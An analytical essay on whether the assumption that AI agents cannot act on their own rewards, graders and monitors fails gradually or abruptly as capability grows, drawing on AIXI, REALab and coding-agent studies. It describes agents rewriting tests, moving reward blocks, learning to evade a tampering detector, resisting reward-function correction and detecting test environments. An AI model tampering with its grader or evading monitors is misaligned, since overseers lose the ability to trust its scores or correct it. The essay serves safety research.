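# Treating an AI agent as separate from its limits: gradual or abrupt failure as capability grows

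## What it means to treat an agent as separate from its limits

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about some outcome, and its designers normally add mechanisms that keep it on task. A reward process scores its behaviour, a grader checks its output, a monitor looks for forbidden actions, permissions restrict what it can access, and an off-switch can stop it. Together, these mechanisms are the agent's enforcement.

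Designers usually make a separation assumption, which is that enforcement acts on the agent but the agent does not act on its enforcement. Strictly, this is false of every agent anyone has built, because the agent's program and the program that scores it run in the same world, often on the same computer. The error does no harm in a chess program, but people disagree about how it behaves as agents become more capable. It may grow in small, foreseeable steps, or it may stay negligible up to some point and then become decisive.

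### The agent and its environment

The assumption appears most clearly in the mathematics of reinforcement learning (RL), a kind of training that makes behaviour more likely when it earns a higher score. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on RL, describes a loop between an agent and its environment. At each time step $t$, the agent receives a state $S_t$, which describes its situation, and picks an action $A_t$. One step later, the environment returns a number, the reward $R_{t+1}$, and a new state $S_{t+1}$. A single function, $p(s', r \mid s, a)$, fully describes the environment by giving the probability of each next state and reward after each state and action. The agent's side of the loop is a policy, a rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. Learning means finding a policy that collects a lot of reward over time.

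Sutton and Barto count whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. A robot's motors and sensors therefore belong to the environment, even though they are inside its body, and so does the computation of its reward. They place reward outside the agent because it defines the task and "thus must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". This is a requirement the modeller imposes, not a finding about any robot. The boundary between agent and environment marks the limit of the agent's control, not its knowledge. An agent may know exactly how its reward is computed, just as a person may know how a Rubik's cube works and still fail to solve it.

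The modeller has a good deal of freedom in choosing what counts as an action. In driving, the actions could be pressure on the pedals, torque on the tyres or muscle twitches. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the line between actions and observations can move as an agent's control and understanding grow. If so, a boundary that suited a weak agent may not suit a more capable successor.

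### AIXI, Alexei and Emmy

The purest version of the picture is AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment at once. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, defines its choice of action in cycle $k$ of a lifetime of $m$ cycles with one formula, which is easier to follow in two parts. Let the percept $x_t$ be the observation and the reward $r_t$ of cycle $t$ together, and let $x_{1:m}$ and $a_{1:m}$ stand for a lifetime's percepts and actions. The first part gives each possible lifetime a weight $w$:

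$$w(x_{1:m} \mid a_{1:m}) = \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,x_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The second part uses the weights to pick the action:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{x_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{x_m} w(x_{1:m} \mid a_{1:m}) \sum_{t=k}^{m} r_t$$

For each possible future, the sum in the first part covers every program $q$ that, when run on a universal computer $U$, would respond to the agent's actions by producing both the actual past and that future. Each program gets a weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so a program ten bits shorter counts about a thousand times as much. The agent averages the total reward across futures, weighting each future by its sum, and takes the action with the highest average, assuming it will also choose the best action at every later step. A computer can't do this calculation exactly and can only approach the answer in the limit.

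The formula has no term for the machine that evaluates it. A program $q$ may contain a teacher, a reward button and the wiring between them, but nothing that happens in $q$ can change how the agent chooses the action with the highest value. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist for this reason, after Descartes, who separated mind from matter.

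*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the problem through two characters. Alexei plays a video game that he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. He can hold every game he might be playing in his head, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, and her choices are facts about that world. The world is bigger than she is, so she cannot hold a complete model of it in her mind. Because she is made of the same stuff as everything else, the world can alter her and she can alter herself. AIXI is a theory of agents like Alexei. Every real AI system is an embedded agent like Emmy, because its own workings and the enforcement of its limits are part of the world it acts on.

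AIXI's dualism leaves it without a model of its own machinery, but such an agent can evidently still have an excellent model of how its reward is controlled. The reward arrives from the environment, so AIXI can learn that its actions influence whoever hands it out. Hutter imagined a robot with an AIXI brain and listed manipulating or threatening the teacher among the matters to study. He guessed that the robot would probably not hack its own reward system, since that would lead to death and little reward in the long run. Demski and Garrabrant instead expect an AIXI with a reward button to take control of the button, because that brings more reward than working out what its owner wants.

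Emmy's situation causes problems for decision-making as well as for the account of reward. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's puzzles, an agent must take either \$5 or \$10, and it decides by searching for proofs about its own source code. Suppose it finds a proof of the statement "if I take the 5 I get 5, and if I take the 10 I get 0". It then takes the \$5, which makes the statement true, because an "if" statement counts as true when its condition is never met, and the agent never takes the \$10. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true, and by Löb's theorem in logic, that is enough for a proof to exist. Given enough time to search, the agent finds the proof and takes the \$5.

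Demski and Garrabrant worry that developers who build powerful systems on confused concepts of agency will be badly placed to understand those systems. They do not use puzzles like the five-dollar one to predict that future systems will be "bad at counterfactuals" and cause harm as a result. They describe dualism as an approximation "especially prone to breaking down as AI systems become smarter", which implies that the error grows with capability but leaves open whether it grows gradually or abruptly.

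Theorists have begun to drop the approximation. The obvious way to repair AIXI is to have the agent treat its own actions as part of the world it must explain. Wyeth and Hutter show that this variant can fail even in a very simple environment that returns each action as the next percept. For some sequences of actions, it never settles on the right prediction, though ordinary AIXI would. Their proof lets an adversary choose the actions, so an agent that chooses its own may never have this problem. A standard correction to the variant's probabilities also restores learning in deterministic environments. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) develop a fuller theory of agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, and can cooperate with a copy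 of itself in a prisoner's dilemma where the classical theory prescribes betrayal.

### Three things "separation" can mean

A coding agent, for example, receives a description of a bug and a copy of the software inside a container, a walled-off workspace on a computer. It can read files, run commands and edit code. When it finishes, a script runs tests, and the result, pass or fail, becomes the agent's reward. The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, trains models on many such tasks. Its pipeline takes real changes from GitHub, splits each into a fix and the accompanying tests, and restores the software to its state before the fix. It keeps a scoring script only if the script fails the broken version and passes the repaired one.

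Separation can be a feature of the designer's model, in which the agent's actions change the code, the code determines the test results, and the results determine the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) shows what this model leaves out, using diagrams in which an arrow runs from each quantity to whatever it can affect. In the ordinary diagram, the reward is a fixed function of the state. The paper adds a node for the reward function that is actually running at each moment, typically a program on a nearby computer, and an arrow into it from the agent's actions. This arrow creates a route to reward that bypasses the task. In the paper's toy example, an agent should push diamonds, and not rocks, into a goal area, but switches on the floor set the reward values of rocks and diamonds. The optimal reward-maximiser sets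 both to +1 and collects everything. If a diagram is correct and has no route through the reward function, the agent has no incentive to interfere there, but the presence of a route shows only that an incentive may exist.

Everitt and colleagues define tampering as interference with the process that produces the score. A coding agent tampers if it rewrites a test file so that the tests always pass. If it leaves the tests alone and hard-codes the expected answers, it is exploiting a badly written test instead. Both are reward hacking, which means earning a high score in any way the designer did not intend, but only rewriting the test file breaches the separation assumption.

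Separation can also describe what the agent is actually able to reach, regardless of the boundary anyone has drawn. Designers can restrict this by running the tests on a second machine, locking the files or cutting the network. The Qwen Team removed later commits from each project's history and disabled network access where tasks did not need it. With these restrictions in place, an automated review of one model's runs still flagged tampering with the tests in 3.69% of runs and tampering with the scoring machinery in 8.25%. Those runs passed 47% and 41% of the time, respectively, compared with 60% for the model overall and 72% for runs in which the agent retrieved a ready-made solution. The barrier around the grader probably held for the most part, while leaked answers remained within reach. But agents may be more likely to tamper with the tests when they are already failing, which could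 also explain the lower pass rates.

An agent's model of its situation may or may not include the fact that a grader exists, where it runs and what it checks. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) analyses the design of agents built on language models, which limits both what the agent can reach and what it knows. The learned model only produces text. A separate program, the runtime, turns the text into actions and holds the permissions and stopping rules, which the model can take into account only when the runtime spells them out in its input. The limit on reach is weaker in coding work, because one of the agent's tools is a command line, which can reach any file that the workspace leaves open, possibly including the grader.

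In practice, a system can have some of these forms of separation without the others. A designer who draws the arrow from agent to grader and then moves the grader to another machine has removed the separation from the diagram but kept it in the barrier. An agent that has read a full description of that remote grader represents its enforcement in detail but still cannot alter it. The reverse happened in an old program repair experiment. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, describes how the experiment evolved programs to match target outputs stored in text files, and one program deleted the files. With nothing left to compare against, the scoring function gave perfect scores to that program and all the others. The barrier had failed, the designers had not allowed for this, and the program had no model of a grader or of anything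 else.

The error in the separation assumption is the mismatch between the designer's diagram and the actual barrier, and measuring it is a separate problem. What the agent represents determines whether it finds the mismatch by accident, as the bred program did, or searches for it, but not how large the mismatch is.

### Choosing the horizontal axis

Calling a failure gradual is meaningful only if we specify the variable this error is plotted against. That variable could be capability, meaning how well a system achieves outcomes across tasks by some stated measure. It could also be training steps, calendar time, or the behaviour that developers have observed so far. Failure is gradual when the error rises in small steps as the variable changes, and abrupt when a small change in the variable takes the error from negligible to decisive.

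The choice of what to plot failure against can even reverse the direction of the curve. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks ranging from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked features one at a time, while hidden tests checked the same features in combination. The gap between the two pass rates is how far the visible score overstates the real result. It measures over-fitting to tests and probably some inability to build large programs, but not tampering. The gap shrinks as capability rises, as scored by the general-knowledge exam MMLU. It grows by about 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program length. It never disappears with more rounds of revision, and in several settings it widens in the later rounds.

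Whether failure looks gradual or abrupt also depends on whether a manager tracks averages or worst cases. The trend with program length is a smooth line through very scattered data, but the worst gap rose from 21 points in programs under 10,000 lines to 100 points in programs over 25,000 lines.

Changing a graph's horizontal axis from capability to time stretches some parts of the curve and squeezes others. Suppose that the share of runs in which a coding agent successfully alters its tests rises by one percentage point for every point it gains on a capability benchmark. The rise is gradual when plotted against capability, but if two releases a month apart differ by 40 benchmark points, the share could go from 2% to 42% in a month. Conversely, if every agent acquires the skill at one sharp threshold but thousands of different agents cross it at different dates, the share across all of them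 rises gradually for years.

Enforcement changes along with the agents, which further complicates the use of calendar time. The Qwen Team argues that no fixed reward function stays effective as a model improves, and describes a cycle in which the grader stops being effective, reward hacking appears, and engineers rebuild the grader. When the team added a quality check on tasks and a monitor on behaviour, the rate at which the model solved benchmark tasks by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56%. Plotted by date, an error with that history rises and then drops sharply with each repair, even if it would have risen smoothly against a grader that nobody repaired.

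In the deleted-files case, perfect scores appeared suddenly after several generations, so the failure was abrupt over the course of training. It is barely visible when plotted against capability, because the programs with perfect scores were still broken.

Observed behaviour is the most misleading axis. The same collection describes an experiment by Charles Ofria, who wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving faster replication. He tested each mutant in an isolated environment and eliminated any that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates in the main population held steady for a while, then began to climb. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they met inputs that identified the test environment. The test results therefore showed no failure, even though the limit was failing steadily over generations.

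Anyone who has to build a control needs to know how failure develops over calendar time, because lead time, the time it takes to build a control and put it in place, is measured in weeks and months. Most of the evidence is plotted against capability or training steps. Converting it to calendar time requires a forecast of how fast capability will grow, and an error in that forecast can mean that a failure expected to be gradual is abrupt.

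## Measuring how far the separation is from true

The separation assumption can fail gradually only if it can be slightly wrong. The case for gradual failure therefore needs a measure of the assumption's error and a proof that little goes wrong while that error is small. Both exist, at least for the part of enforcement that gives an agent its feedback.

### A decision process with corruptible feedback

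In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) get such a number by adding one function to the standard mathematics of RL. Their corrupt feedback Markov decision process keeps the usual states, actions and transition probabilities but splits the reward into several parts.

The true reward $r(S_t, A_t)$ defines the task. Evaluators judge the agent by it, and nothing the agent does can alter it. The agent learns from something else, its feedback. At each step it submits a query $K_t$, and a feedback function $\delta$ produces the true answer, $D_{t+1} = \delta(S_t, K_t)$. Whoever designs the agent chooses $\delta$, which might return a reward, a demonstration or a rating of some proposed action. In ordinary RL the query is simply the action the agent has just taken, and $\delta$ is the same function as $r$. Finally, a corruption function $c$ turns the true answer into the one that the agent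 observes:

$$\tilde{D}_{t+1} = c(S_{t+1}, K_t, D_{t+1})$$

The function $c$ takes as an input the new state $S_{t+1}$, which the agent's action helped bring about, so the agent can affect its own feedback. For feedback, the separation assumption is that $c$ changes nothing, so $c(s, k, d) = d$ for every state $s$, query $k$ and answer $d$. When feedback is a number, the gap between $\tilde{D}$ and $D$ measures how wrong this assumption is at a given step.

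Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. The true reward is how satisfied the user would be under the preferences they had before the assistant influenced them. If the assistant gets the user hooked on games, the user becomes easier to please and the ratings go up. The function $c$ accounts for the difference between the ratings and the true reward.

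The formalism assumes that $\delta$ expresses what the designer wants, so it covers only tampering, not badly written tests. It applies most naturally to rewards, grades and ratings, but Kumar and colleagues note that an earlier model of the off-switch problem also fits it.

### Scores stored in movable blocks

REALab is a simulated 3D world in which these corruptions come from ordinary physics. An agent walks around rooms collecting apples. In most simulators, nothing in the simulated world can affect the channel that delivers the agent's reward. REALab instead stores the reward in a register made of two blocks on the floor, and the agent reads the distance between them along one axis as the reward value. The agent can push, carry or throw the blocks like anything else in the room.

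At each step, the software writes a new reward by moving one block, the offset block, until its distance from the original position of the other, the base block, equals the reward. It reads the reward by measuring the offset block's distance from the base block's current position. The next write therefore corrects any error the agent causes by nudging the offset block, but if the agent pushes the base block five units away from the offset block, every later reading is five too high.

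REALab can measure the gap between what the software wrote and what the agent read, but this measurement doesn't show whether the agent caused the gap on purpose or by bumping into a block on its way to an apple. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend comparing each agent's corruption and task performance with those of a baseline agent. REALab also leaves part of the separation in place, because its agents cannot access their own source code or internal activations.

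### A bound for a fixed policy

A short calculation shows when the error stays small. Take an agent with a fixed policy, and scale its feedback so that the error at any one step is at most 1. Suppose that at each step, whatever has happened so far, the agent has a chance of at most $\varepsilon$ of corrupting its feedback from then on, as it does by moving the base block. By step $t$ it has had $t$ opportunities, so the chance that its feedback is corrupt is at most $t\varepsilon$, and so is the expected error at that step. Adding up the steps of a task of length $H$ gives

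$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{total error}\right] \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{H} t\varepsilon \;=\; \varepsilon\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2}$$

For a task of 1,000 steps, $\varepsilon = 0.000001$ limits the expected total error to about 0.5 out of a possible 1,000. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the limit is about 500. That limit is loose, since the expected total is about 368 if the chance is exactly 0.001 at every step and each corrupted step adds the full 1.

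The bound depends heavily on how long the corruption lasts. If each incident spoils only one reading, as when the agent nudges the offset block, the bound falls to $\varepsilon H$, which is 1 instead of 500. If the corruption persists, the bound grows in proportion to $\varepsilon$ but with the square of the task length $H$, so an agent with $\varepsilon = 0.000001$ could accumulate an error of about 50 over 10,000 steps.

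None of these curves has a threshold. The bound doubles when $\varepsilon$ doubles, and a developer who can measure $\varepsilon$ can work out how much trouble to expect.

The total error matters because training selects the policy with the highest observed score. Suppose the same $\varepsilon$ holds for every policy the agent could adopt, and call the resulting bound $B$. In ordinary RL, each policy's observed score is then within $B$ of its true score. The observed score might be $B$ too high for the chosen policy and $B$ too low for the best one, so the chosen policy's true score is at most $2B$ below the best. With $\varepsilon = 0.000001$ and 1,000 steps, $2B$ is about one point over the whole task. This bound is the strongest argument for gradual failure that the formalism supports.

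The argument depends on the cap of 1 per step. In experiments with REALab, an ordinary RL agent that learned to move the blocks had returns roughly 300 times as large as those of an agent with secure rewards. A designer can restore the cap by clipping the observed score, but has to remember to do it.

A small total error can also do damage if it falls in the right place. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) studies an outside attacker who sees each state, action and reward and can alter the reward before the learner receives it. The size of the attack is the summed gap between true and altered rewards, the same total that the bound limits. The attack succeeds if it makes the attacker's chosen policy look optimal. If two policies' true scores differ by 0.3, a total error of 0.5 is enough to reverse their order.

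### Why a better optimiser escapes the bound

Observing an agent measures $\varepsilon$ only for its current policy. Further training or a more capable successor brings a different policy with a different $\varepsilon$. Suppose a lever in the corner of a room overwrites the reward register. A policy that never goes near the corner has an $\varepsilon$ of zero, while one that pulls the lever corrupts its feedback with certainty, even though the room and its physics are the same. The bound holds for both policies, but measuring $\varepsilon$ for the first gives no information about the second, and the best policy can switch abruptly from one to the other.

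Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, ran the comparison in REALab. In their main task, small apples are worth 1 each, and a large apple worth 10 sits behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the gap between true and observed feedback exceeded 10 at any point.

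| What the agent learned from | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards, through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |
| Rewards read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Rewards read from the blocks, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, read from the blocks | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately drawn action, read from the blocks | 6% | 13.7 |

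The agent with secure rewards had nothing to gain from the blocks but still disturbed them in 6% of episodes. A prediction based on that figure for an agent trained on the blocks would have been off by a factor of 13. The size of the gap is uncertain because the tampering rate of ordinary RL agents varied by 20% across three training runs, but the collapse in true return leaves little doubt that the agent trained on the blocks had learned to tamper with them.

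The detector is an even clearer case of a measurement that failed once an agent was optimised against it. It caught every episode of tampering by an ordinary RL agent that it had not seen before. Uesato and colleagues then trained an agent against it, penalising suspected tampering and ending the episode early if the detector was more than 50% confident. The agent learned to spin between the two blocks and shift each a little at a time. It tampered without ending the episode in 46% of cases.

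The last row of the table shows that the learning rule affects $\varepsilon$ as well. Here the feedback is approval, a rating that already takes an action's long-term consequences into account. The agent draws two actions independently from its policy $\pi$. It carries out one of them and asks for approval of the other, the query $k$. Suppose that the action it carries out leads to a state $s'$ in which every rating is too high by the same amount, $c_{s'}$. The average update to the policy is then

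$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'})\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big]$$

where $\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)$ is the direction of adjustment that makes $k$ more likely. The final factor is zero, because probabilities sum to 1 and making some actions likelier makes others less likely. The corruption therefore drops out on average, and tampering earns no credit. When the agent asks about the action it has just carried out, $c_{s'}$ depends on $k$, the right-hand side no longer splits in this way, and tampering pays.

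The proof holds only if corruption raises every rating equally, so it doesn't cover an assistant that persuades its user to rate one kind of answer more highly. No learning rule can handle every possible corruption, because $c$ might replace all feedback with a constant.

These experiments varied what the agents learned from and how they learned, but not how capable they were, so they don't show how tampering changes with capability. Kumar and colleagues expect tampering to become more likely as capability rises, because more capable agents find opportunities more easily and recognise their value sooner. This fits a practical difficulty they had: when they put the blocks too far from the apples, agents did not explore enough to discover that tampering was possible. A test would then have shown an $\varepsilon$ close to zero even though the opportunity existed.

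But tampering can also be a sign of weak optimisation. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) describes agents with simulated needs. To keep those needs satisfied, the agents could either fetch a key and open a door or use an extra tamper action. Every trained agent used the tamper action. They fetched the key in 73% to 92% of episodes but got through the door in at most 17%. Measured by their own reward, they did less than half as well as the best runs that solved the task. A better optimiser would have opened the door, so in this setting more skill might have lowered the error.

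A developer who wants the bound to hold through further training has to limit $\varepsilon$ for every policy at once. A barrier that actually keeps the blocks, or the test files, out of the agent's reach can establish that limit, but observing the agent's behaviour can't.

### Leakage across a boundary

The corrupt feedback process requires a designer to know where the feedback is. A more general measure applies to any boundary between an agent and the rest of the world. It is how much knowing the rest of the world would help you predict what the agent does next, if you already knew everything about the agent's interior and its current inputs and outputs. The boundary is perfect in the inward direction if knowing the rest of the world wouldn't help at all, and it leaks a little if it would help a little.

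Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, puts this into mathematics for living systems generally. He divides the world at time $t$ into the interior $V_t$, the outputs $A_t$, the inputs $P_t$ and the environment $E_t$. Conditional mutual information, written $I(X; Y \mid Z)$, is the average number of bits that $Y$ reveals about $X$ to somebody who already knows $Z$. The two leaks at each step are

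$$\text{inward: } I\big((V_{t+1}, A_{t+1});\, E_t \mid V_t, A_t, P_t\big) \qquad \text{outward: } I\big((P_{t+1}, E_{t+1});\, V_t \mid A_t, P_t, E_t\big)$$

Critch then combines the leaks from each step, for example by taking their average or maximum. Suppose a coin is tossed in the environment at every step, and with probability 0.001 a hardware fault copies the result into a blank part of the agent's memory. The inward leak is 0.001 bits per step. If the fault instead happens once in 1,000 steps, always at the same step, the average is still 0.001 bits, but the maximum is one bit, which is enough for the agent to learn whether a monitor is on.

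This measure gives the gradual view some support of its own, because a system with a slightly leaky boundary is still very nearly an agent in the textbook sense. Treating a system as an agent means describing it by a decision rule, which predicts its next interior state and output from $V_t$, $A_t$ and $P_t$ alone. Critch points out that such a rule can be perfectly accurate only if the inward leak is zero. More generally, the smallest error any rule can reach, measured in average extra bits of surprise, is exactly the inward leak. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, a leak of 0.001 bits means that knowledge of the environment shifts the probability of any next move by at most about two percentage points on average.

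An agent that fits the textbook definition can still tamper with its limits, however. When a coding agent overwrites its tests, it sends the command through its ordinary output. This counts as an action rather than a leak, so the outward leak can be zero even if the agent rewrites every test. An AIXI with a reward button would have a perfect boundary and might still seize the button. Conversely, a training update counts as a large inward leak because it changes the agent's weights without passing through its inputs, even though this is how the developer means to control the agent. Leakage is a good measure of side channels, such as a power supply whose fluctuations reveal what a program is computing, but a poor measure of whether enforcement will hold.

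It also shares the weakness of $\varepsilon$. Mutual information depends on which histories of the world are likely, which the agent's policy partly determines. In a test environment where hardly anything varies, even a weak boundary will appear to leak very little.

### What a causal diagram leaves out

Everitt and colleagues' causal influence diagrams avoid this dependence on observed behaviour. The arrows show how an agent's decisions, the rewards it maximises and other variables affect one another, and what the agent knows when it decides. If no path of arrows runs from a decision through the reward function to a reward, the agent has no incentive to tamper with that function, however capable it becomes. So if the diagram is right, the error does not grow with capability.

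When there is a path, the diagram doesn't show how strong the incentive is. A lever that works once in a million pulls and one that always works produce the same diagram. If a reward function already gives the maximum score in every state, the agent has no reason to tamper with it, but the diagram still has the same arrows.

The diagrams are most useful for comparing designs. In a version of the rocks-and-diamonds world, the reward function starts out wrongly rewarding rocks, and a visit to the user corrects it to reward diamonds. Everitt and colleagues consider agents that evaluate their plans with their current reward function, not the one they will have later. Such an agent has an incentive to prevent the correction if it foresees how the correction would change its later behaviour, so it avoids the user and gathers rocks. If the agent instead plans as if it would keep following its current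 reward function, its diagram has no path of arrows through the future reward function. It therefore has no incentive to protect or change that function, so it doesn't avoid the user and ends up gathering diamonds.

That guarantee assumes that the reward function scores states of the world rather than its own future settings, and that it has no direct effect on the world. The second assumption could fail if an agent shows its reward function to others to persuade them that it will cooperate. This effect might be tiny, but an arrow in the diagram shows only that an effect exists, not how large it is. The proof no longer applies once that arrow is added, and a quantity such as $\varepsilon$ is needed to measure whether the damage is large.

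### An agent that predicts its own actions

An agent's own model of the world can also contain the separation that its designer assumes. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* describes the boundary as "part of the map, not the territory" and considers what happens when an agent discovers this. It predicts that the agent will keep its capabilities, much as people went on acting after they learned that they were made of atoms. That is only an analogy, but a more exact test is possible with joint AIXI, a variant of AIXI that treats its actions as part of the world it must explain.

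Ordinary AIXI weighs its hypotheses by how well they predict its percepts. Joint AIXI weighs them by how well they predict the whole history, including its own actions, so its actions change what it believes about its environment. Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI can fail to learn an environment that merely echoes its actions, and their proof also shows how large the failure is. For some sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI gives to the whole sequence of true percepts falls towards zero as the history grows, so its total surprise grows without limit. For ordinary AIXI, that probability stays above a fixed positive number for every sequence of actions, which keeps its total surprise bounded.

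The correction that restores learning in deterministic environments is a simple one. The universal distribution behind AIXI, $\xi_U$, loses some probability at each step, because some of its programs stop producing output. The correction rescales what is left so that the chances of the possible next symbols $\omega_t$, given the symbols so far $\omega_{<t}$, add up to 1:

$$\hat{\xi}_U(\omega_t \mid \omega_{<t}) = \frac{\xi_U(\omega_t \mid \omega_{<t})}{\sum_{\omega'} \xi_U(\omega' \mid \omega_{<t})}$$

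With this change, the probability of the correct next percept tends to 1 if the history continues forever, even if an adversary picks the actions. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it extends to stochastic environments, though that question is open. They also describe another mixture of the same hypotheses, which updates its weights only on percepts. It gives every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that ordinary AIXI would, so its total extra log loss stays bounded.

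A more thorough repair puts the agent inside its own set of hypotheses. Joint AIXI chooses its actions by a calculation harder than any of the programs it considers can perform, so none of its hypotheses describes the agent correctly. Reflective AIXI removes this mismatch with an oracle that can answer questions about machines that use the same oracle. Meulemans and colleagues build on this idea and prove that if the true universe, agent included, is among an agent's hypotheses, its predictions converge on the truth. They also construct a set of hypotheses that meets this condition. An agent can therefore give up the separation in its own model and still learn, at least if it has unlimited computing power. But these theorems describe ideal agents, whose capability is already at its limit, as their history grows longer. They don't show how the error changes as a limited agent becomes more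 capable.

If agent and environment were truly separate, the prior probability of a universe would equal the probability of its agent times the probability of its environment. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that under any prior of AIXI's kind, which favours short programs, the universe's true prior probability can exceed that product by an arbitrarily large factor. This factor is roughly two to the power of the number of bits saved by describing agent and environment together instead of separately. Their proof uses an artificial family of universes in which agent and environment share a core program, but they extend it to any templates with common parts that an observer could recover from the behaviour of the whole.

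An AI agent and a monitor built from the same base model have a lot in common. If the agent makes a dangerous mistake in 1% of cases and the monitor misses 1% of dangerous mistakes, a designer who treats the two as separate would expect one unnoticed mistake in 10,000 cases. If they have the same blind spots, the rate could be as high as one in 100.

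## How steady gains in skill can produce a sudden breach

The bound on feedback error rises in proportion to $\varepsilon$, the agent's chance of corrupting its feedback at each step. But $\varepsilon$ depends on the agent's skill, and it can stay near zero for a long time as skill improves, then climb steeply. Simple arithmetic produces this pattern in at least three ways: through chains of steps, repeated attempts and growing networks. All three assume the agent tries to get past its enforcement throughout, so they don't depend on a change in what it chooses to do.

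### Chains of steps

Suppose a breach takes 20 successful actions in a row and one failure ends the attempt. If each action succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the attempt succeeds with probability $p^{20}$. This is about 1% when $p$ is 0.80, 12% at 0.90, 36% at 0.95 and 82% at 0.99. An agent that improves from 0.80 to 0.99 scores about a quarter higher on a test of single actions but becomes about 70 times as likely to complete the breach.

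This curve has no break. The chance of success rises from about one in a million at $p = 0.5$ to one in 1,250 at $p = 0.7$, so it grows several hundredfold before reaching 1%. A developer who tests 100 attempts will probably see no successes at either level. The breach seems sudden partly because the test is too small to show this earlier growth.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same arithmetic to work out how long a chain an agent can complete. The agent's chance of finishing falls to $s$ at a length of

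$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

An agent that gets each step right with probability $p = 0.99$ has an even chance of finishing a chain of 69 steps. Raising $p$ to 0.999, a gain of 0.9 percentage points, extends that chain to 693 steps, about ten times as long.

Some evidence suggests that real tasks behave roughly like this. The research organisation METR gave AI agents 170 tasks, mostly in software, and measured how long each took a person. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that the results fitted reasonably well with a constant chance of failure for each minute a task takes a person. On that model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance on a one-hour task has a 25% chance on a two-hour task.

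### Repeated attempts

An agent that rarely breaches its limits may still do so once if it runs often enough. If each of $n$ independent runs has a chance $q$ of a breach, the chance of at least one breach is $1-(1-q)^n$. Over 10,000 runs, this is about 10% if $q$ is 1 in 100,000, 63% if it is 1 in 10,000, and almost 100% if it is 1 in 1,000. Even at 1 in 1,000, a developer who tests only 100 runs has a 90% chance of seeing no breach.

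Repeated attempts also make a chain dangerous at a lower level of skill. If an agent attempts the 20-step breach in each of 10,000 runs, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1% at $p = 0.5$, 31% at 0.6 and over 99.9% at 0.7, even though a single run at 0.7 succeeds less than 0.1% of the time.

The value of $q$ varies from one input to another, and a few unusual inputs often account for most of the risk. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test input is to produce an unwanted output, even if it has not yet done so. They fit a trend to the ten riskiest inputs and extend it to larger sets of inputs. When they used 900 inputs to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. This is good evidence that a smooth quantity can be used to predict a rare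 failure. But the method assumes that the inputs in real use resemble those in the test, and people trying to break a model change their inputs as they learn.

Runs of the same model may also share a weakness, so breaches in different runs may not be independent. Suppose one model in 100 has a flaw that lets it breach its limits in 1% of runs, and the other 99 never breach theirs. The average chance per run is still 1 in 10,000, but a developer who runs one model 10,000 times has only a 1% chance of any breach, compared with 63% if the runs were independent. If the model does have the flaw, the developer should expect about 100 breaches.

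### Paths through a network

A breach can also become possible suddenly as an agent gains new abilities, even if its existing abilities don't improve. In a network model, each point is something the agent could reach, and a link joins two points if the agent can get from one to the other. A breach needs an unbroken path from the agent's starting point to the mechanism that enforces its limits.

If the links are random, how far a search can spread depends on $k$, the average number of links per point. A search that follows links outwards finds about $k$ new points from each point it reaches, so it soon dies out if $k$ is below 1 but can spread through much of the network if $k$ is above 1. *Bifurcations and Phase Transitions in the Origins of Life* (2025) describes this change, called percolation, as a sudden transition from small, isolated clusters to a large, interconnected system.

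In a very large random network with an average of $k$ links per point, the share $S$ of points in the largest cluster satisfies $S = 1 - e^{-kS}$. The share is zero at $k = 0.9$, about 18% at 1.1 and 58% at 1.5. The chance of a path between two randomly chosen points is $S^2$, so it rises from almost zero to 3% and then 34%. A developer who tests only for complete paths would find hardly any until $k$ passes 1. If the developer could map the clusters, their growth would give some warning, because the average point belongs to a cluster of two points at $k = 0.5$ and ten at $k = 0.9$. Real computer systems aren't random, and engineers often divide them deliberately, so their thresholds may be at different values of $k$.

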